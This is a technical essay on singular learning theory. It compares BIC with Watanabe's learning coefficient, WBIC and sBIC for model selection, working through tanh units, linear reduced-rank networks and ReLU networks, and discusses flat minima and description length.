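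The same review gives two rules for finding λ when K combines functions of separate parameters. If K is the sum of those functions, λ is the sum of their coefficients. If K is their product, λ is the smallest coefficient. The Gaussian in the plane has K = (a² + b²)/2, so λ = ½ + ½ = 1. The tanh unit has K = a²b²/2, so λ = ½.

For the free energy, Watanabe (1999), in *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation*, proved the corresponding law. With w₀ a true parameter, it reads

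F = n Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + a bounded random term

The proof that Watanabe, in *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities*, gives for the average free energy first removes the randomness. He replaces the log-likelihood by its expectation and defines

F₀(n) = −log ∫ exp(−n K(w)) φ(w) dw

After subtracting the part that even the true distribution would need, the average free energy lies between F₀(n/2) minus a constant and F₀(n). Halving n changes the leading term, λ log n, by only λ log 2, so both bounds grow at the same rate. The growth of F₀ can be found from the poles of the function ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw. These poles are negative, and the one nearest zero is at −λ and has order m. For the tanh unit, ζ(z) = 2^(−z)/(2z+1)², which has a double pole at −1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

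*Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models* (2026) gives the error from using d/2 instead of λ as (d/2 − λ) log n. For the tanh unit with a million observations, this error is 10 bits, and omitting the log log n term adds another 3.8 bits. Suppose a Bayesian compares the unit with the zero function at equal prior odds, and the best fit is the zero function. BIC gives odds of a million to one for the zero function, but the actual odds are about 100 to 1.

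The formulas also differ in that BIC starts from the loss at the best-fitting parameter, while Watanabe's formula starts from the loss at a true parameter. The best-fitting parameter has a lower loss because it also fits noise. In a regular model with d parameters, this gain averages d/2 nats. Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006), in *Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds*, report a result by Fukumizu that under certain conditions the gain in multilayer networks grows like log n, as fast as the BIC penalty. Watanabe's theorem assumes the weights lie in a bounded region, where the gain stays bounded.

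### A two-part code that uses the volume

The two-part code of Urdshals and colleagues, whose codewords reflect parameter volume, has redundancy that grows at the same rate as the free energy. For every true distribution in the model, the same code achieves redundancy λ log n − (m−1) log log n, up to a bounded term, where λ and m depend on that distribution, so the sender does not need to know the true distribution in advance.

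The sender finds the best-fitting distribution, moves to a nearby point on the agreed grid, sends that point's codeword, and then encodes the data using the distribution at that point. For the tanh unit at a million observations, the region around the zero function covers about 1 per cent of the square, so the function's codeword is 6.5 bits long before rounding up.

The proof splits the redundancy into the length of the codeword, n times the divergence from the truth to the chosen grid point, and a chance fluctuation. The best fit lies within order 1/n of the truth and the grid point within order 1/n of the best fit, so the divergence term stays bounded. A standard inequality for sums of independent variables bounds the fluctuation. The codeword's length depends on the volume around the grid point, but the volume law describes the volume around the truth. To relate the two volumes, the proof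 requires every probability in the model to stay above a fixed positive constant. The KL divergence then behaves like a squared distance, up to constant factors, so the nearly correct region around the grid point lies between two such regions around the truth, whose tolerances differ by a constant factor. Changing ε by a constant factor changes −log V(ε) by a bounded amount.

The theorem applies in the limit of large n and assumes a finite alphabet, which rules out Gaussian noise. Urdshals and colleagues regard this restriction as a convenience of exposition, and one can also change the example to satisfy it. Let x come from a finite set and let y be a coin flip with heads probability 1/(1 + exp(−a·tanh(bx))). If the true coin is fair, K is again a²b² times a positive function, so λ and m stay the same.

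The independence assumption is less plausible for text, where the paper calls it a severe weakness. The paper suggests treating each full context window as a single observation. The alphabet then consists of all possible windows, so the lower bound on their probabilities becomes tiny. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and windows of 2,048 tokens, the constants in the proof allow an error of about 32,000 bits per unit of λ in either direction, whereas log₂ n is only 30 for a billion windows. The real error may be far smaller, but the theorem alone does not show that λ log n dominates the description length of any language model trained so far. That claim rests on the paper's quantization experiments.

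### Would better coordinates remove the effect?

A sceptic could object that all this results only from how we parameterize the model, since description length should depend on the distributions and the cross is a property of the parameters. The objection has some merit for N(w³,1), because substituting u = w³ gives N(u,1), which is regular.

But the substitution alone does not change the learning coefficient. A uniform prior on w becomes a density proportional to |u|^(−2/3), which is infinite at zero, and the near-optimal region keeps the same prior probability. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) states the general rule that analytic changes of coordinates leave local coefficients unchanged, because the prior density changes to compensate for the stretching. The coefficient rises from 1/6 to 1/2 only if one also replaces the transformed prior with a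 uniform prior on u.

Even the first step fails at the cross. Using the slope c = ab and b as coordinates collapses the arm b = 0 to a point, but c = 0 still gives the zero function for every b.

No choice of two coordinates makes this model regular at the zero function. Around any distribution in a regular two-parameter model, all small changes are, to first order, combinations of two fixed ones. But when a rises slightly from zero, the unit's output changes in proportion to tanh(bx), so the shape of the change depends on b. Each positive b gives a different direction, and two coordinates can't cover them all because even tanh(x), tanh(x/2) and tanh(x/4) are not combinations of one another.

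Amari and colleagues describe the same geometry by merging all parameters that give the same function. This shrinks the cross to a point, leaving two pieces of surface that touch only there. At that point the set of distributions has a tangent cone, a fan of directions, instead of the flat tangent space of a regular model. N(w³,1) has no such point because its distributions form an ordinary smooth line that is poorly parametrized by w.

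The objector can accept the point about coordinates but question the prior. Jeffreys' prior, which *On the minmax regret for statistical manifolds* (2020) interprets as the uniform distribution over a statistical model, gives the same answer in all coordinates. Near the centre of the cross, its density vanishes like |a|·|b|³. In the notation of the volume law, h is 1 for a and 3 for b, so the exponents are 1 and 2. This gives λ = 1 and m = 1, as in a regular two-parameter model.

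Watanabe proves more generally that Jeffreys' prior gives λ ≥ d/2 when the model contains the true distribution. He also proves that for three-layer networks it gives exactly λ = d/2 with multiplicity 1, even if the Fisher matrix is degenerate at the true parameter.

Normalised maximum likelihood, a code that uses no prior, has a similar effect. It gives each data set a probability proportional to the likelihood of its own best fit, so its code length exceeds that of the best fit by the same amount for every data set, including data from the zero function. This excess must grow at least as fast as log n, because the tanh unit is a regular two-parameter family away from the cross.

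So the objection succeeds, but it also shows that the choice of prior determines the coefficient of log n here, whereas in a regular model, exchanging one smooth positive prior for another changes only the constant term. A claim about what "a Bayesian" prefers is therefore incomplete without a stated prior. Jeffreys' prior is an odd description of how people use networks, because its density is zero at the parameters that represent smaller networks. Weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, corresponds to a Gaussian prior, which is positive there.

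Watanabe recommends Jeffreys' prior for finding the true size of a network, but not for prediction. The expected excess loss on the next observation is about λ/n, so when the true function is zero, Jeffreys' prior gives about twice the expected excess loss of a uniform prior.

Amari and colleagues note that when weights that compute the same function are merged into a single point, a smooth prior on the weights becomes infinitely dense at the singular points. They conclude that this prior favours networks with fewer hidden units by an infinite factor. With finite data the factor is finite. The zero function has about 100 times the prior share of the function at a = b = ½ at a million observations, and about 4,700 times at a billion.

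They also warn that singular points affect training in a way unrelated to code length. Near the centre of the cross, the output's derivatives with respect to both parameters are small, so gradient descent moves slowly there whatever the data are. The training loss then plateaus, even when the true parameter is a regular point far away. So a network staying near a simple function during training does not show that it is biased toward short descriptions.

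### What non-identifiability buys

The fan of directions at the zero function is also useful for learning. In *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models*, Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025) ask when a model can learn at least something from any data that contain a pattern. They assume unlimited data and use squared error. If the average of Y depends on X and X has a density, the best network of any fixed architecture with sigmoid-like units, biases and a linear output predicts Y better than the best constant. For ReLU networks, X doesn't need a density, but the last hidden layer needs at least two units.

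Their partial converse concerns smooth models that contain a constant function. Suppose the Fisher matrix is positive definite at the parameters for that constant, and only nearby parameters give nearly the same function. Then, under mild further conditions, the model's best fit to some non-constant pattern is the constant.

The paper compares logistic regression, σ(α + βx), with the one-unit network γ + δσ(α + βx), where σ is the logistic function. Suppose x is normally distributed and Y is a coin flip whose probability of heads is slightly above ½ when |x| < 0.67 and slightly below ½ otherwise. Near the constant prediction ½, logistic regression can add only a constant and a multiple of x. Neither correlates with this symmetric pattern, so if the pattern is weak enough, the best logistic fit is ½ everywhere.

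The network can represent the constant ½ with δ = 0 and any α and β. It can then add a small multiple of whichever curve σ(α + βx) improves the fit. A steep curve, close to a step at x = −0.67, explains a third of the explainable variance.

The two extra parameters add almost nothing to the network's description length when the true function is constant. With Gaussian noise and a true mean of ½, the logistic model is regular at the truth, with λ = 1. For the network, the divergence is c² + δ²β² up to bounded factors, where c = γ − ½ + δσ(α). Both c and the product δβ contribute ½ to λ, so λ is again 1, and m = 2 makes the leading terms of the network's description length slightly smaller in total than those for logistic regression. BIC counts four parameters for the network and two for logistic regression, so its penalties differ by 20 bits at a million observations.

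Non-identifiability does not guarantee this ability to learn. The unit a·tanh(bx) is singular at the zero function, but every function it can produce is antisymmetric in x, so with symmetric inputs it learns nothing from a symmetric pattern such as this one. Chatterjee and Sudijono show that a smooth model that always learns something must violate one of the conditions of the converse, and in the models they discuss, that condition is identifiability. The result also covers only the best attainable fit, not how many observations the network needs or whether gradient descent finds that fit.

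### Many units, one input

The gap between λ and d/2 becomes much wider with more hidden units. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives an upper bound on the coefficient for networks with one hidden layer, any number of inputs, units and outputs, and no biases.

For a network with one input, one output and H hidden units, where the true function is zero and all weights are zero, the bound depends on which derivatives of the activation function do not vanish at 0. For tanh, these have orders 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. The orders are added from the smallest up, using at most H of them, until the sum reaches H. If the last order would take the sum past H, only the fraction of it that fits is counted. The number of orders counted, including any fraction, is an upper bound on 2λ.

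With H = 1, λ is at most 1/2. This bound is exact, and a remark in the paper also gives m = 2. With H = 100, the first ten odd numbers add up to exactly H, since 1 + 3 + … + 19 = 100, and λ is at most 5. Kurumadani notes that for tanh units with one input, the bound agrees with the exact value Miki Aoyagi obtained earlier. The network with H = 100 has 200 weights, so its BIC penalty at a million observations is 1,993 bits, while the leading term λ log n is 100 bits.

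This happens because the Taylor coefficients of the output are sums such as Σaᵢbᵢ and Σaᵢbᵢ³, and when the bᵢ are near zero, their high powers are so small that only the first few sums noticeably affect the distribution. The activation function therefore also matters. For a hundred units, the rule gives 6.8 with the activation eˣ − 1, which has nonzero derivatives of every order at 0, and 5.2 with swish, a smooth relative of ReLU.

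If the true function needs some hidden units, each of them adds half its number of weights, as in a regular model, and the calculation above applies only to the redundant units. An older bound in Watanabe's paper on Jeffreys' prior, for networks with biases, has the same form but adds ½ for every redundant unit when there is one output, which gives 50 for a hundred redundant units.

Kurumadani's bound applies to networks with a single hidden layer and an analytic activation, which excludes ReLU, and the network must be able to represent the truth exactly. The bound also requires certain functions of the input to be linearly independent, which can fail when the inputs take only a few values. With two or more inputs, the bound can exceed the true coefficient, as he shows for networks with linear hidden units.

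## Linear networks with a hidden layer: where BIC overcharges

The cross of correct weights in the tanh unit comes from multiplying one weight by another, so it does not need a curved activation. A linear network with one hidden layer keeps the multiplication and drops the curve:

y = BAx + noise

The network maps an input x with M entries to N outputs, BAx, plus Gaussian noise with variance 1. A is the H × M matrix that feeds the H hidden units, and B is the N × H matrix that turns them into outputs. Statisticians call this model reduced-rank regression, because the rank of BA (the number of independent directions in its output) cannot exceed H. Miki Aoyagi and Sumio Watanabe found its learning coefficient, λ, for all sizes in 2005, so *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2019) uses the model to test estimates of λ.

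Below, the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and the prior density is smooth and positive. If C is the true N × M matrix, the divergence is K(A,B) = ½‖BA − C‖², half the sum of the squared errors in the entries of BA. Figures without a named source are the author's own calculations.

### Symmetric directions and spare hidden units

For any invertible H × H matrix G, replacing A by GA and B by BG⁻¹ leaves the product BA unchanged. This symmetry is continuous, unlike the reordering of tanh units, and it makes the Fisher matrix degenerate at every choice of weights.

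A network with three inputs, three hidden units and three outputs has 18 weights. If C has rank 3, A and B must both be invertible. B can be any invertible matrix, with A = B⁻¹C, and the symmetry maps any such pair to any other. These pairs form a nine-dimensional surface, and K rises quadratically in the other nine directions. This case is therefore minimally singular, with λ = 9/2 = 4.5. Murfet and colleagues prove this by writing down suitable coordinates around each pair.

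This description of the correct pairs requires B to be invertible. When C has a lower rank, the description leaves out correct pairs in which B is not invertible, and those pairs can lower λ.

If the true function is zero, the network can produce it with B = 0 and any A, which again leaves nine directions free. It can also produce it with both matrices nonzero, if A sends every input into one plane of the three-dimensional hidden space and B maps that plane to zero. It takes two numbers to choose the plane, six more to choose A and three to choose B, so these pairs form an 11-dimensional family. Only seven of the 18 directions change the function, which lowers λ to 7/2 = 3.5.

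At such a pair, the symmetry supplies only seven of the 11 free directions, so removing the symmetric directions cannot explain this figure. The other four change which input direction A maps to zero and which output direction B can produce. G cannot change either, because it acts only inside the hidden layer. These four directions exist because the hidden layer has more units than the true function needs.

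In a second 11-dimensional family the roles are reversed, and A maps every input to a line that B maps to zero. The two families meet, like the arms of the tanh unit's cross, and the multiplicity is again 2.

If C has rank 1, the largest family has ten dimensions, which gives λ = 4. If C has rank 2, the largest families have nine dimensions, as many as the symmetry provides, but two of them meet. In general, counting dimensions this way gives only an upper bound on λ, because K could be even flatter where families cross, but the exact formula shows that the count gives the right value here.

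### The Aoyagi–Watanabe formula

Liu and Suzuki reproduce the formula as a table of cases. Let r be the rank of C. If M + r ≤ N + H, N + r ≤ M + H and H + r ≤ M + N, then

λ = MN/2 − (M + N − H − r)²/8

with m = 1, provided M + N + H + r is even. If that sum is odd, λ is larger by 1/8 and m = 2.

When one of the inequalities fails, m is 1, and λ is MN/2 if H + r > M + N or (HN − Hr + Mr)/2 if M + r > N + H. Swapping M and N in the second case gives the remaining one.

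For three inputs, three hidden units, three outputs and r = 0, the formula gives 4.5 − 9/8 + 1/8 = 3.5. BIC charges (18/2) log n whatever the true rank is. At a million observations the charges are:

| True rank | λ | m | BIC, bits | λ log n, bits | With the multiplicity term, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 2 | 179.4 | 69.8 | 66.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 179.4 | 79.7 | 79.7 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2 | 179.4 | 89.7 | 85.9 |
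| 3 | 4.5 | 1 | 179.4 | 89.7 | 89.7 |

These are only the leading terms. With a standard normal prior on every weight and a best fit of exactly zero, the Bayesian code uses 67.6 bits more than the best fit, close to the 66.0 in the first row.

The single-layer model y = Cx + noise, with nine weights and no hidden layer, can represent exactly the same functions as the network with 18 weights, so the two models always fit equally well. The single-layer model is regular and has λ = 4.5 whatever the true function is. When the best fit is zero, a standard normal prior on its nine weights gives 89.7 bits, 22 more than the network. With equal prior odds, the posterior odds therefore favour the network by more than four million to one, whereas BIC would favour the single-layer model by 10²⁷ to one.

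So the rule that fewer parameters win at equal fit fails here by a wide margin, because the factorisation induces a different prior on C. Independent normal weights in A and B put much more prior probability near low-rank matrices than independent normal entries of C do.

In *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty*, Mattei (2019) conjectures that, for a fixed number of parameters, λ shrinks as a network gets more layers, and that this may explain why deep networks resist overfitting. The comparison is loosely consistent with this conjecture, but the effect depends on the width. With six or more hidden units, λ is 4.5 for every 3 × 3 matrix, so the leading term no longer favours low rank. With 1,000 hidden units, the network has 6,000 weights and the BIC penalty is 59,795 bits, while λ log n is still 89.7 bits.

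### What BIC gets wrong

A statistician using BIC computes it for each candidate model and picks the model with the smallest value. BIC omits the determinant term of the Laplace approximation, but in the linear network that determinant is zero for every A and B, so the derivation already fails at the Laplace approximation.

In practice statisticians often correct part of the error by hand. Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian Information Criterion for Singular Models*, explain that users of BIC for reduced-rank regression typically set d to the dimension of the set of matrices the model can produce, which is H(M + N − H), rather than to the number of weights. This removes the symmetric directions but not the extra ones that appear when the true rank is below H. For three inputs, three outputs and a true rank of 1, the coefficients of log n are:

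| Hidden units | Half the weights | Half the dimension | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 4.5 | 4 |

With a million observations, going from one hidden unit to three adds about 30 bits to the Bayesian description length. The corrected BIC adds a penalty of 40 bits, and the literal BIC adds 120. Both versions of BIC are therefore biased toward small networks, and the corrected version has the right coefficient only for the smallest model that contains the truth.

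Drton and Plummer also measured the error in another singular model, a mixture of two normal distributions with three parameters. They drew 200 data sets at each of several sample sizes from 50 to 100 and computed the marginal likelihood (the averaged probability whose negative logarithm is the free energy). When the data came from two well-separated components, twice its logarithm, measured relative to the true distribution, fell by 2.98 for each unit of log n, close to the parameter count of 3. When the data came from a single normal distribution, it fell by 1.62, close to the 1.5 that the theory predicts with λ = 3/4. The singular rate therefore appeared in samples of 100 or fewer, although the theorem behind it concerns the limit of large n.

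BIC's excess penalty leads to wrong choices when the data only moderately support a larger model, and to overconfidence when the choice is right. In an analysis of 143 changes in the exchange rates of six currencies, Drton and Plummer found that BIC overstated the certainty that two hidden factors suffice. Earlier Monte Carlo calculations had put the probability of a third factor at 12 per cent under one prior and 2 per cent under another. The gap between those figures shows that the bounded terms also matter at this sample size.

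As Murfet and colleagues observe, anyone who followed the literal BIC would almost never adopt a deep network.

### WBIC: averaging the loss at a higher temperature

Watanabe proposed a replacement that requires neither λ nor the true distribution, the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion, or WBIC. The statistician chooses a prior and raises the likelihood to the power β = 1/log n. She then draws weights from the resulting posterior, whose density is proportional to

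φ(w) · p(x₁|w)^β · … · p(xₙ|w)^β

and averages the total loss n Lₙ(w) over the draws. This average is the WBIC of the model, and the lowest value wins. Physicists would call β an inverse temperature. At a million observations it is 0.072, so the posterior is about as wide as an ordinary one based on 72,000 observations.

The volume law determines the choice of β. If the near-optimal volume shrinks like ε^λ, the average of nK(w) under weights proportional to exp(−βnK(w)) is λ/β. A single quadratic direction, for instance, contributes 1/(2β). Setting β = 1/log n therefore gives λ log n, the term that appears in the free energy, whereas the ordinary posterior (β = 1) gives only λ. Watanabe proves that exactly one value of β makes the average equal to the free energy, and that this value times log n tends to 1.

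WBIC shares the free energy's leading terms, but it has a random error that grows like the square root of log n, and it omits the free energy's bounded part. In the model N(w,1) with a uniform prior on [−10,10], its value is about 3 bits too low because it leaves out the bits added by the wide prior. Friel, McKeone and colleagues (2015), in *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*, found in practice that WBIC generally performed adequately with informative priors but could err in the same direction, systematically overestimating the marginal likelihood, particularly in small samples. Imai (2019), in *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*, traced this bias to a bounded term, and correcting for it reduced the bias in his experiments.

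One can also estimate λ by running WBIC at two inverse temperatures and dividing the difference between the two averages by the difference between the two values of 1/β. Liu and Suzuki tried this on a linear network with three inputs, three hidden units, four outputs and a true rank of 3. They obtained 6.33, whereas the exact value is 6 and half the number of weights is 10.5.

### sBIC: averaging over the possible true ranks

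One could instead use the exact values of λ, but they depend on the true rank, which the statistician is trying to find. Estimating the rank from the fitted matrix does not help, because a fitted matrix almost always has the highest rank the model allows, and using that rank just gives the corrected BIC again.

Drton and Plummer get around the circularity by averaging. Their singular Bayesian information criterion, or sBIC, works as follows.

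1. Fit each candidate model i, with hidden widths i = 0, 1, 2 and so on, by maximum likelihood.
2. For every rank j up to i, approximate the marginal likelihood that model i would have if the true rank were j. This is Lᵢⱼ, the maximum likelihood of model i multiplied by (log n)^(m−1)/n^λ, with λ and m taken from the exact formula for width i and rank j.
3. Give the smallest model the score L₀ = L₀₀.
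4. Working upwards, solve for the score of each larger model:

Lᵢ = (Lᵢ₀L₀ + Lᵢ₁L₁ + … + LᵢᵢLᵢ) / (L₀ + L₁ + … + Lᵢ)

5. Choose the model with the highest score. Its logarithm is the sBIC.

The equation in step 4 has the unknown Lᵢ on both sides, but it is quadratic and has exactly one positive solution. If a smaller model has a high score, the average gives more weight to the lower penalties that apply when that model is true. The resulting penalty is never larger than the corrected BIC's.

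Drton and Plummer say that they motivated these equations heuristically and did not derive them. They prove that, under suitable conditions, sBIC picks the smallest true model in the large-sample limit, and that for any true model sBIC differs from the log marginal likelihood by a bounded amount.

Their main simulation uses 15 inputs, 10 outputs and a true matrix of rank 5, with singular values (its strengths along five directions) of 1.2, 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. With 300 observations, sBIC selected rank 5 in the vast majority of 200 runs, while the corrected BIC selected rank 3 or 4 in nearly all of them. With 1,000 observations, each selected the wrong rank only twice.

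The penalties explain the difference. At 300 observations, the weakest direction improves the fit by roughly 48 bits, of which about 13 come from fitting noise. The corrected BIC rejects the fifth hidden unit because its penalty for adding the unit is 66 bits. If the true rank were 4, the unit would add 3 to λ, a penalty of 25 bits, and sBIC gives that possibility some weight. At 1,000 observations, the signal alone improves the fit by 115 bits and the BIC penalty is 80, so both criteria accept the unit.

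WBIC's choices varied more in the same simulation. Drton and Plummer do not count this against WBIC, because they used the default prior from Watanabe's published code and expect a better prior to improve the results. sBIC requires known values of λ, or at least bounds on them, while WBIC requires posterior samples.

On real data, the benefit of sBIC over BIC varies. Mattei predicted 20 variables from 30 others in three data sets and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. On one data set, the ranks chosen by BIC and sBIC both gave a squared error of 8.67. On another, sBIC reduced the error from 10.5 to 9.79. On the third, BIC's rank gave an error of 16.5, which was worse than the 14.9 from a regression with no rank limit, while sBIC's gave 14.7.

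### A criterion meant to improve on both

In 2024, Liu and Suzuki proposed a third criterion, LS (for "learning under singularity"). It adds λ log n to the training loss of the Bayesian predictive distribution, which is the average of the model's distributions over the ordinary posterior. Unlike sBIC, LS doesn't depend on the best-fitting parameter, which may be hard to find or may not exist. If λ is known, its error relative to the leading terms stays bounded, while WBIC's grows like the square root of log n. If λ has to be estimated from WBIC, LS loses this advantage, as Liu and Suzuki acknowledge.

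The experiments are limited. The linear-network experiment computed the criterion for a single model and did not test whether it selects the right rank. On two mixtures of normal distributions, with two and three components, LS and WBIC at its standard temperature both selected the correct number. WBIC selected one component too many only when β was multiplied by ten. In the first example, WBIC's margin was just 0.24 nats, against 1.6 for LS, so LS may be more stable, but two examples are too few to establish this. The bound on λ quoted for mixtures also depends on the true number of components, so a user would need to know the answer in advance. sBIC was designed to avoid this circularity.

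### Why BIC can still find the right number of hidden units

Despite its errors, BIC may still pick the right network given enough data. In *Consistent estimation of the architecture of multilayer perceptrons*, Rynkiewicz (2008) studied networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units and Gaussian noise. He chose the number of hidden units that maximises the best log-likelihood minus a penalty, and proved that as the sample size grows, this choice converges to the smallest number of units that can represent the true function. BIC's penalty meets the proof's conditions, even though the Fisher matrix is degenerate for every network with too many units.

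The theorem assumes that the true function is in the model, that all weights lie in a bounded region, and that the number of units has a known upper limit, which can be as high as a million. It also assumes that each unit's vector of input weights is at least a fixed distance from zero. For the tanh unit, this condition would remove the arm b = 0 of the cross and leave the arm a = 0.

With bounded weights, unnecessary units can improve the fit by only a bounded amount through fitting noise, so a penalty that grows without limit eventually exceeds the improvement. For unbounded weights, Rynkiewicz takes Fukumizu's log n result to mean that BIC is no longer consistent. The growth rate alone does not establish this, because whether the improvement exceeds the penalty depends on the constants.

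Rynkiewicz's proof works for any penalty whose difference between network sizes grows without limit but more slowly than n. Penalties of log log n and √n per hidden unit both qualify. At a million observations, the first is 3.8 bits per unit and the second is 1,443. Both select the right network in the limit, but they cannot both be the length of the same code. Consistency is therefore almost no evidence about whether (d/2) log n is the correct number of bits.

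The difference matters when someone uses the size of the gap between two models, not just its sign. In the 3 × 3 example with a true rank of 1, the corrected BIC and the free energy both select one hidden unit over three more reliably with more data. But BIC overstates the odds in favor of one unit by a factor that grows like √n, about 1,000 at a million observations.

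## ReLU networks: curvature as a measure of description length

Replacing the linear network's hidden units with ReLUs preserves part of its symmetry. A linear hidden layer allows any invertible mixing of its units, while a ReLU layer allows only reordering them and rescaling each by a positive number. The rescaling alone makes the Fisher matrix degenerate at every weight vector of interest. It also undermines a popular way of estimating description length from the shape of the loss, which treats flat minima as simple.

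As before, inputs are standard normal and the noise has variance 1 unless stated otherwise. Figures without a named source are the author's calculations.

### A free direction at every hidden unit

Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α therefore leaves the network's output unchanged for every input.

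Murfet and colleagues derive the degeneracy of the Fisher matrix from a rescaling symmetry. Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor leaves the network's output unchanged. The output's derivatives with respect to these parameters therefore satisfy a linear relation, and so do the rows of the Fisher matrix. A single hidden unit with a nonzero incoming weight or bias is enough to make the matrix degenerate. At a true parameter, the Hessian of the divergence (its matrix of second derivatives) is also degenerate, so the Laplace approximation is never valid there.

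Tanh units have no such freedom. Kenji Fukumizu proved in 1996 that the Fisher matrix of a network with one hidden layer of tanh units is degenerate only if the network has a redundant unit, meaning that some unit has zero incoming or zero outgoing weights, or that two units compute the same function up to sign. For a single tanh unit, the degenerate parameters form the cross ab = 0. In a ReLU network, every parameter setting that uses a hidden unit is degenerate, even when no unit is redundant.

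The rescaling causes much bigger problems for measures based on curvature than for the parameter count, which it changes only a little on its own. A network with ten inputs, 100 hidden units, one output and no biases has 1,100 weights and 100 free directions. Counting 1,000 parameters instead of 1,100 lowers the BIC penalty at a million observations from 10,962 bits to 9,966.

### Flat valleys and short weights

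In 1993 Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp proposed training networks to minimise the combined description length of their weights and errors. A weight that tolerates noise can be described with fewer digits. According to *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018), this compression view originally motivated variational methods for networks, which fit a distribution over the weights instead of a single value for each.

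*Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) relates the number of digits needed to specify the weights to the shape of the loss. It defines a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays roughly constant. Around the trained weights, it places the largest box, with edges parallel to the weight axes, in which the outputs stay nearly the same. To send a weight, the sender repeatedly halves the interval of allowed values, writing a 0 or a 1 for the half that contains the weight, until the remaining interval fits inside the box. If the box has half-width Δ along a weight's axis, that weight takes −log₂ Δ bits plus a constant, so doubling the half-width saves one bit.

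They added this length to the training loss as a penalty and tried it on a noisy classification task with 200 training points, on which no method can get below 9.27 per cent error. Ten ordinary networks ended between 1.1 and 1.4 percentage points above that limit, while ten trained with the penalty ended at most 0.25 points above it. The penalty switched off all hidden units but one, whose incoming weight grew to 30 or −30, so it does not simply favour small weights. It worked as a training method on this task, whether or not the theory behind it is right.

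The theory is sound for regular models, where every curvature is positive. The tolerable error in each direction is inversely proportional to the square root of the curvature, and adding up the digits needed for that precision gives the determinant term of the regular formula. But if a weight has no effect on the output, its half-width Δ is infinite, so −log Δ is minus infinity, and so is the description length of the whole network. The halving procedure avoids this because a weight can't take fewer than zero bits.

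Murfet and colleagues locate the problem in the volume. If the model is minimally singular, with a divergence that is a sum of d′ squares with coefficients c₁, …, c_d′, then, up to a constant,

−log V(ε) = (d′/2) log(1/ε) + ½ Σ log cᵢ

In a regular model, d′ equals d at every minimum, so the first term is constant and curvature determines which minimum is simpler. When d′ can vary, the first term usually matters more than curvature. At a tolerance of one in a million, an extra free direction saves 10 bits, as much as making one curvature a million times smaller. They also note that Smith and Le, and separately Zhang and colleagues, later based Bayesian accounts of generalisation on the Laplace approximation while acknowledging that it is inappropriate for networks.

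### One function at fifty times the curvature

A common patch is to ignore the zero eigenvalues of the Hessian and apply the regular formula to the rest. A single ReLU unit is enough to test it:

y = a·ReLU(bx) + noise

Let the true function be ReLU(x). For positive b, the output depends only on the product ab. Half of the inputs are negative and contribute nothing, so the divergence is K = (ab − 1)²/4. The correct parameters form the curve ab = 1. On that curve, the Hessian has diagonal entries b²/2 and a²/2 and off-diagonal entries ab/2. Its eigenvalues are 0 and (a² + b²)/2, so its determinant is zero.

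The nonzero eigenvalue is 1 at (1, 1) and 50 at (10, 0.1). Half the base-2 logarithm of 50 is 2.8, so the patched formula adds 2.8 bits to the description length even though the function is the same. At (1000, 0.001) it adds 9.5 bits, and the number of added bits has no upper limit.

Measuring description length by the valley's width alone is a mistake because it ignores the valley's length. The strip of nearly correct parameters around the curve is seven times thinner at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1). But the rescaling that moves a stretch of the strip from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) also makes it seven times longer, so its area stays the same. With a uniform prior on the square −10 ≤ a, b ≤ 10 and a tolerance of one in a million, the whole strip fills 0.0046 per cent of the square, so describing the function takes 14.4 bits. This figure is the same wherever on the curve training stopped.

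Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's box passes this test. At (10, 0.1) the output is ten times less sensitive to a and ten times more sensitive to b than at (1, 1), so the weight a needs 3.3 fewer bits and b needs 3.3 more. These changes cancel only because the unit has as many incoming weights as outgoing ones. In the network with ten inputs and 100 hidden units, making all incoming weights ten times larger and all outgoing weights ten times smaller widens 1,000 edges of the box and narrows 100. This shortens the description by 2,990 bits without changing the function the network computes.

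### Dinh's objection and a partial reply

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, proved that rescaling a ReLU network's weights can change its flatness, under most definitions then in use, without changing the function it computes. In a network with one hidden layer, any minimum with a nonzero Hessian can be rescaled this way until the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and trace exceed any chosen bound. Measuring many eigenvalues instead of only the largest doesn't avoid the problem, because if the Hessian has rank r and the smallest layer has m weights, rescaling can push at least r − m eigenvalues above any bound at once.

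Another definition measures sharpness by the highest loss within a fixed distance of the minimum. One can shrink the first layer's weights, and enlarge the second layer's to compensate, until the point where the first layer is zero falls within that distance. At that point the network gives the same output for every input, so the minimum counts as sharp. Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar construction for the version that searches for the highest loss only within a random subspace.

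Measuring the volume of the connected region of low loss fails in the opposite way. They show that this volume is infinite around every minimum with nonzero weights in both layers, so it cannot rank those minima. The near-optimal volume V(ε) avoids this problem because it is a share of the prior. If R bounds the size of both weights in the one-unit example, the area of the strip grows like log R and the area of the square grows like R², so the share falls as R increases. A volume measures description length only relative to a prior that sums to one, and calling a minimum "flat" does not specify that prior. Researchers still measure volumes, and *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) comes with code for doing so in networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

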